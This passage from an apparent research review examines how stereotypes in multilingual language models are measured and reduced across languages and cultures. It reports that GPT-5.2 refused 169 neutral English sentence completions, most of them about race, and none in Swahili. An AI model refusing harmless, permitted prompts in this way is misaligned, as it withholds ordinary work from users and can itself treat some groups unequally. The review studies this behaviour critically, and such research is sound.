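where k is the number of valid answers and X is how many of them chose the stereotype. If a model chose the stereotype seven times out of ten, it would score 0.4. If it chose the stereotype three times out of ten, it would also score 0.4. The score therefore measures how consistently a model picks one side, whichever side that is. A model that chose at random each time would average about 0.25.

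The average was 0.220 for Canada, 0.279 for Australia, 0.301 for Spain and 0.329 for Mexico. Gender scored highest in Australia and religion in Canada. These averages are fairly close to what random choice would give, and the posts from different countries differ in topic. Sun rightly treats the gaps as descriptions of these posts, not as effects of the country. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, are well behind current ones.

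Sun's study is more useful for showing how to collect local wording, but it compares the same groups everywhere: women with men, White people with Black people, and Christians with Muslims. A researcher who used this method with these categories in India would miss caste.

Together, these studies support a moderate version of the premise. Some stereotypes, many of them about gender and age, occur in many places, so tests for different countries can share some items. Others are so local that only people from the area would think to include them.

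*Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries* (Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2025) describes how stereotypes from one language can influence a multilingual model's behaviour in another. If so, testing only for locally familiar stereotypes isn't enough, because a model could introduce people to prejudices from elsewhere. Translated test items would then help check for these prejudices, a use the survey doesn't mention.

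### Whether partial coverage is enough

Machine generation has made collecting stereotypes less work. PaLM 2 generated the candidates for SeeGULL Multilingual, so the annotators only had to judge them. However, a model might not generate stereotypes that it hasn't learned. These omissions matter less when testing the same model, which is unlikely to repeat those stereotypes, than when testing another model that may have learned them.

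People still have to do the checking. Bhutani and colleagues covered only 23 countries because of the cost and availability of annotators. They also limited the groups to nationalities and regions, and their choice of languages depended on how well models could write in them. Sun started with 55,619 posts, and three people had to judge each of the roughly 26,000 that passed the automatic filters, which makes about 78,000 judgements for three kinds of bias in four languages.

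Tests that reuse a dataset can also leave out some of its stereotypes. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) applies a method that works only when the group comes before the attribute and the attribute stays the same when the group changes. Of the 304 stereotypes in SHADES, 194 met these conditions in English and 158 in Chinese.

Full coverage does seem infeasible for now, but that doesn't mean the field must move beyond datasets, because an incomplete dataset can still be useful. If a model calls Dalits unintelligent, one test item is enough to reveal the problem, and the model's developer can act on it even if nobody has written a test for Nepal.

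Tests with partial coverage cannot show that a model is fair. Bhutani and colleagues warn against using their dataset alone to declare a model free of stereotypes. The existing tests tend to leave out languages with little data and groups with little influence over research, so good results may be weakest as evidence that a model is fair to the people most at risk.

Partial coverage can also reveal differences between languages. Bhutani and colleagues asked four models which of four nationalities fitted a description such as "orderly", and allowed them to answer that they were unsure. GPT-4 Turbo picked the stereotyped nationality 43% of the time in the original languages and 34% when asked the same questions in English. Mixtral's figures were 21% and 15%. Random guessing among the four nationalities would give 25%, so Mixtral's figures alone don't show a preference for stereotypes. Still,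 testing only in English would have understated how often both models picked the stereotyped nationality. Gemini Pro picked it slightly more often in English.

A realistic goal would be to cover the most widely spoken languages and the best-documented local prejudices first. The counts by Gamboa and colleagues suggest that researchers were still far from meeting even this goal at the end of 2024.

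### What could replace the datasets

Ramesh and colleagues name no replacement for datasets, and the better benchmarks they ask for would run into the same problem of scale. This is true even if they object only to narrow datasets, which would fit their abstract's criticism of practices "narrowly focused on specific dimensions and types of biases". They would then be asking for broader datasets, but by their own argument nobody can make them broad enough.

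Two studies from 2026 come closer to an alternative. *StereoTales* has 23 models write stories in ten languages, then looks for statistical associations between the characters' attributes, so it can find stereotypes that nobody listed in advance. Researchers still have to choose which attributes to record. All 247 people who rated the associations were in the United Kingdom, so they may have missed what an association means to people elsewhere.

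The other approach compares models with existing surveys of people. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, had six models rate an imaginary job candidate on a 100-item personality questionnaire. They told the models only the candidate's sex and that the company had decided to hire the candidate. They measured the gap between ratings for women and men with Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the average standard deviation.

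The researchers compared these gaps with those between women's and men's descriptions of themselves on the same questionnaire in each country. For emotionality, the self-reported gap was 0.41 in Korea and 0.98 in the United States. Claude Opus 4.5 had a gap of 2.04 in Korean, about five times the self-reported gap there. DeepSeek had a gap of 0.11 in Chinese, compared with a self-reported gap of 0.65 in Hong Kong, which the researchers used as a stand-in for mainland China.

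This method needs no list of stereotypes, and human data already exist for 48 countries. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people describing themselves are doing a different task from a model rating a stranger. A model's repeated answers may also vary less than different people's answers, which would make its d larger. Matching the human figure wouldn't make a model fair, since its rating of an individual would still depend on sex. The method also requires survey data from each country, and there is no comparable questionnaire for caste.

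Both methods reduce the need to list stereotypes in advance, but they still require people to supply categories, ratings or survey answers, so it matters who those people are.

### Who should build the tests

Ramesh and colleagues call interdisciplinary and multicultural teams "crucial" to identifying, measuring and reducing harm. They give no evidence for this, but later projects provide some.

SHADES shows the need for several disciplines. The researchers wanted templates in which they could replace one group with another, which meant marking the words that had to agree with the group's name. Speakers without training in grammar found this hard, so contributors with a background in linguistics wrote the templates.

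There is also a good case for multicultural teams, but a mix of nationalities isn't enough. SHADES had contributors who speak Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, yet its categories include neither caste nor religion. Most contributors were male, middle class and in their mid-20s. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may lack stereotypes from minorities within a region, and that an international collaboration is not the same as local people developing technology for themselves.

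*Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* describes a similar problem. The study used six annotators, three men and three women, from four parts of India. This worked for stereotypes about region and religion, but the data collected on caste and gender identity wasn't reliable. The paper suggests that the annotators may not have known enough about the marginalised groups and their experiences.

Gamboa and colleagues describe one project in which researchers held community workshops with women in rural India and collected sentences that expressed Hindi ideas about gender. The sentences associated men with curiosity and women with reserve. None of these projects compared a varied team with a uniform one on the same task, so it is hard to say how much a team's composition matters. But they suggest that a team testing for caste prejudice should include Dalits, not just Indians in general.

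## Reducing bias across languages: transfer from English and shared values

Outside English, researchers have put much more effort into measuring bias than into debiasing, which means changing a model or its training data to reduce the measured bias. Of the 106 papers that Gamboa and colleagues reviewed, 74 (about 70%) included no debiasing. They suggest one likely reason is that many debiasing methods need specially prepared text, which is hard to find in other languages.

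It would therefore be convenient if debiasing a multilingual model in English also worked in its other languages. It might, because the model uses the same network for all of them. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin et al., 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models represented facts similarly across languages and switched to language-specific processing only at a late stage. If a model stores the association between women and nursing once for all languages, weakening it in English should weaken it in the others too.

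### The early evidence from Chinese

Ramesh and colleagues' most hopeful example of this was an experiment on mBERT, an early multilingual model. Liang, Dufter and Schütze described it in *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations* (2020). They took 23 masculine and 23 feminine English words, such as "father" and "sister", and found the direction in embedding space that best separates the two groups. They then removed that direction from every embedding in every layer of the model, using the same kind of subtraction that Zhou and colleagues had used to separate grammatical gender from the gender of people.

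To test the result, they gave the model sentences of the form "___ is a nurse" for about 300 occupations and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she". Their score is the average gap between the logarithms of the two probabilities. In Chinese, it fell from 1.39 to 1.22, which means the likelier pronoun was typically about 4.0 times as probable as the other before and about 3.4 times after.

This improvement is small, and the combined probability of the two Chinese pronouns fell from 31% to 17%, so the model had also become worse at recognising that a pronoun belonged in the gap. Poor transfer was only part of the problem, because the method also did little for mBERT in English. The typical ratio there fell from 5.3 to 3.8, compared with a fall from 7.2 to 1.4 in the English-only version of BERT.

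Ramesh and colleagues call the Chinese result promising but say that further study is needed. They also warn against careless use of zero-shot transfer, in which a model applies to one language what it was trained to do only in another. They reason that how similar two languages are may not indicate how similar their speakers' values are. Even if the transfer worked perfectly, a remedy designed around English stereotypes might not affect prejudices that English speakers don't share.

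### Less bias, sometimes in the wrong language

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) ran a much larger test in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, evaluating seven models in 20 languages, including English. Three of the models often continued a text in a different language from the prompt, and one of these, Llama 3 Instruct, used the prompt's language only 15% of the time. The researchers dropped these three and trained the other four further, using only English data.

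They compared two methods for reducing stereotypes and toxicity, which includes insults, threats and obscenities. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples of harmless text. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one harmless and one harmful, and trains the model to make the harmless reply more probable and the harmful one less probable.

| Training in English | Effect in other languages | Main costs in other languages |
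|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 95,000 debiasing sentences | Bias fell on all three tests in nearly all cases | Worse answers to questions, more text in the wrong language, less varied text |
| DPO on 1,100 debiasing examples | Bias fell on all three tests for two of the four models | Less fluent text |
| Fine-tuning on 95,000 non-toxic comments | Toxicity rose | Worse answers to questions, more text in the wrong language, less varied text |
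| DPO on 25,000 examples about toxicity | Toxicity fell in all four models | Less fluent text in two models, more text in the wrong language in a third |

The fine-tuning dataset was nearly 90 times as large as the DPO dataset, so the table does not show which method is better at reducing stereotypes. When Neplenbroek and colleagues fine-tuned the models on only the harmless replies from the small DPO dataset, bias did not fall reliably. They think DPO might have done better with more data.

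In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 continued a German prompt with toxic German before the English training. After the training, its continuation was harmless but no longer in German. This replaces one harm with another for German speakers, since the model now works less well in their language. The fall in toxicity was still real, because the researchers scored only text in the right language, and two of the models became less toxic without switching languages more often.

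For most of the models, toxicity fell further in languages with more text on the web, with moderate correlations (between 0.4 and 0.6). Speakers of low-resource languages, who already get the worst service, would therefore gain the least from English training. Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend debiasing a model in the language people will use it in.

Most of the tests were translations from English, so their results cannot show whether local stereotypes became weaker. Encouragingly, outside English the training often reduced kinds of bias that the training data did not cover. If it reduced bias about disability or physical appearance in this way, it might also reduce bias about caste, but the researchers did not test for that.

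Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, found similar transfer with a different method. They gave Aya Expanse, one of the models in the previous study, multiple-choice questions such as what nationality a "wealthy" person is. They then trained it in English to choose "Unknown" instead of the stereotyped answer. Afterwards, it chose stereotyped answers less often in all ten languages they tested.

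Facts were much harder to remove. In one case, the researchers trained the model in English to forget that an invented author had won the Prix Goncourt. It then named a different prize in English but still named the Prix Goncourt in French. The stereotype training may have transferred better because it taught the model something simpler, to pick "Unknown" in questions of this kind. Without an added safeguard, the model also began giving neutral answers to unrelated questions. If this explanation is right, the model might still express the same stereotypes in a story.

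Another option is to use debiasing data from several languages at once. In *Multiple-Debias*, Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) balanced Wikipedia text in five languages by swapping words such as "he" and "she". After training on this text, the models received an instruction in the relevant language that helped them recognise and suppress biased wording. mBERT's average distance from an ideal gender score of 50 fell from 4.7 to 2.2 points with the best version of the method, but rose to 10.0 with a single-language version of the word-swapping.

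Even this method had uneven results. One version brought the Chinese score to 50 but moved the German score from 8.5 to 11.9 points away from 50. The test was a machine translation of CrowS-Pairs, and the lists of words to swap were also translated from English, so this approach covers more languages but not necessarily more cultures' prejudices.

### Two commercial models in English and Swahili

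These experiments used fairly small models that researchers could retrain. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) tested two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which companies had trained to avoid harmful output. They compared the models' completions in English and Swahili, which has far less training data. They combined 50 sentence openings, such as "A ... tends to", with descriptions of social groups to make 4,900 prompts, and used Google Translate for the Swahili versions. Both models completed every prompt in both languages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each completion contained a stereotype.

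| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: completions with a stereotype | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.2: the same, for race and ethnicity only | 39.2% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.2: refusals | 169 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: completions with a stereotype | 37.9% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: refusals | 0 | 0 |

The overall stereotype rates were almost the same in the two languages, but the content often differed. For both models, the judge rated fewer than half of the pairs of completions as similar in meaning. When asked what people would think of a successful woman, Gemini wrote in English that she was "bossy or difficult" and in Swahili that perhaps she had been lucky or had help. Both answers are sexist, but a fix for the first might not affect the second.

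The clearest difference is in the refusals. GPT-5.2 declined 169 prompts in English, 104 of them about race or ethnicity, and none in Swahili. The prompts were neutral, so these refusals protected nobody. Refusing to complete a harmless sentence because it mentions a Black person could also be a representational harm. Zhang and colleagues think the model was reacting to particular English words, which would fit with safety training done mostly in English, but they could not look inside the model to check.

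The reported refusal rate of 17.8% for "Black person" seems to be the group's share of all refusals (30 of 169). If the group appeared in all 50 sentence openings, GPT-5.2 refused 60% of the prompts about it.

The refusals may also explain most of the 12-point difference on race. The published statistics are consistent with 600 prompts about race in each language, with 235 stereotyped completions in English and 307 in Swahili. A refusal contains no stereotype, so the judge probably counted all 104 English refusals as unbiased. Without them, the English rate is 235 out of 496, or 47.4%, and the gap shrinks to about four points, which could easily be chance. When it answered, GPT-5.2 may have been about as likely to stereotype in English as in Swahili.

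Native speakers also found errors throughout the study's Swahili prompts, including a made-up word for "Sikh". Zhang and colleagues argue that awkward translations stay closer to English and so make the differences between languages look smaller. That may be true of awkward grammar, but a wrong name for a group could just as easily make the completions differ more.

The AI judge is another source of error. A native speaker checked its judgments of whether two completions had similar meanings and agreed on 95% of 200 pairs, but nobody checked its decisions about stereotypes. On a separate task, detecting stress in social media posts, its accuracy was 90% in English and 82% in a Swahili translation. These doubts apply less to the refusals, since it is hard to see how translation errors alone could have eliminated all 169.

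### How much the languages share inside a model

Tumurchuluun and colleagues tested more directly whether stereotypes in different languages depend on the same parts of a model. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some respond to recognisable subjects, such as family roles or mental illness. The researchers selected features that responded differently to stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers, switched them off one at a time, and measured how bias changed on SHADES in English, Spanish and Dutch.

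They counted a feature as working similarly across languages if the standard deviation of its effects was less than half the average size of those effects, ignoring sign. Suppose switching off a feature changes the bias score by −0.08 in English, −0.10 in Spanish and −0.12 in Dutch. The standard deviation is about 0.016 and the average size is 0.10, so the ratio is 0.16 and the feature qualifies. If the changes were −0.10, +0.02 and −0.01, the ratio would be about 1.2 and the feature would not qualify.

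Only 6% to 18% of the features qualified, depending on the model and the autoencoders. None had similar effects across different kinds of bias, such as age and gender. Switching off a feature often made the measured bias worse. In one of the four sets of features, fewer than half of the changes in measured bias were reductions.

This suggests that engineers can't just find a few "stereotype features" in English and remove them for every language. The share might be even lower for languages less closely related than these three. But the criterion is hard to meet for features with tiny effects, where random variation can be larger than the effect. Retraining also changes many features at once, so these results are compatible with the transfer that Neplenbroek and colleagues found.

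### Whether to limit where models are used

If methods for reducing bias in English work only partly in other languages, one response would be to use each model only in the languages and cultures it was built for. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this view to *You Reap What You Sow* (Talat, Névéol and colleagues, 2022) and reject it as impractical.

The attribution seems to be a misreading. *You Reap What You Sow* does contain the statement that models "should only be used for languages that they have been developed for", but in a description of what sustains the dominance of English, which Talat and colleagues are criticising. They object that teams in the United States built most of the largest models of the time, mainly from English text, and that other languages were incidental even in multilingual models. People elsewhere then receive a model with another culture's assumptions. For example,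 the idea that parental leave is for mothers is a stereotype in the United States but not in Sweden, where parents share the leave.

Talat and colleagues recommend testing for bias in the specific context of each language a model works in. They also want comparable datasets from many cultures, ideally for all languages. Their disagreement with the survey is about datasets, since Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury think such coverage is infeasible.

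Somebody could defend the restriction, so the survey's argument against it is still relevant. Ramesh and colleagues point out that many countries have people from all over the world, who speak several languages and influence one another's speech. Even English has many regional and social dialects. There are too many cultures to build a separate system for each, and no obvious way to decide which system a person in a mixed city should use.

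This is a good argument against a strict rule. Such a rule would also hurt people whose languages have no model of their own, because they would lose a tool that is imperfect but may still be useful. The argument is less convincing against a milder policy that would let a company offer a model in Swahili but not call it safe in that language until Swahili speakers had tested it. This policy would help because, as the GPT-5.2 results show, English tests alone would have given a misleading picture of when the model refuses.

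### Whose values would be shared

Ramesh and colleagues say that multilingual models need "shared value systems that take into account diverse cultures" instead of separate systems. They discuss this idea in only one sentence, where they also concede that some cultural differences may go unacknowledged. They don't say who would choose the values or what a model should do when cultures disagree.

"Shared values" could mean a small set of values that nearly all cultures accept, such as not insulting people because of their birth. These values would rule out much of what bias tests look for. But people often agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires, so they would give a model little guidance in the cases where it needs it.

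In some cultures, people discourage pregnant or breastfeeding women from eating nutritious food. The survey uses this example to show that models may lack local knowledge, but a model that knew all about the taboo would still have to decide what to tell a woman from such a community who asked what to eat. Following the custom could harm her health, while ignoring it would put an outside view of health first, one that may well be right but that not everyone involved shares.

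Another problem with a compromise between cultures is that people within a culture disagree. Where caste prejudice is common, a model that adopted the majority's values could adopt the prejudice too. Dalits might reasonably prefer a principle from another culture to the one their neighbours hold. So "taking into account diverse cultures" can't just mean adopting what most people in a place believe.

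Talat and colleagues partly answer the question of whose values should count. They want developers to state openly which values a system contains and to base their definitions of fairness on input from communities the system could harm. Dalits, for example, would have a say in how a model treats caste. These steps would not resolve conflicts between or within vulnerable groups, but outsiders could see what the developers had chosen and object to it.

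Choudhury returned to the subject later in 2023 in *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, written with Abhinav Rao and others. The paper favours models that can reason about ethics over models aligned with one fixed set of values. It argues for "in-context ethical policies", which give a model its ethical principles along with the task. A hospital and a religious charity could then use the same model with different policies.

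This approach suits a world of many cultures better than a single shared system does, and it doesn't require training a separate model for each culture. But it leaves the hardest choice to whoever writes the policy. The pregnant woman might get different advice from the hospital's model than from the charity's, and somebody would still have to decide whether there are policies that no model should follow.
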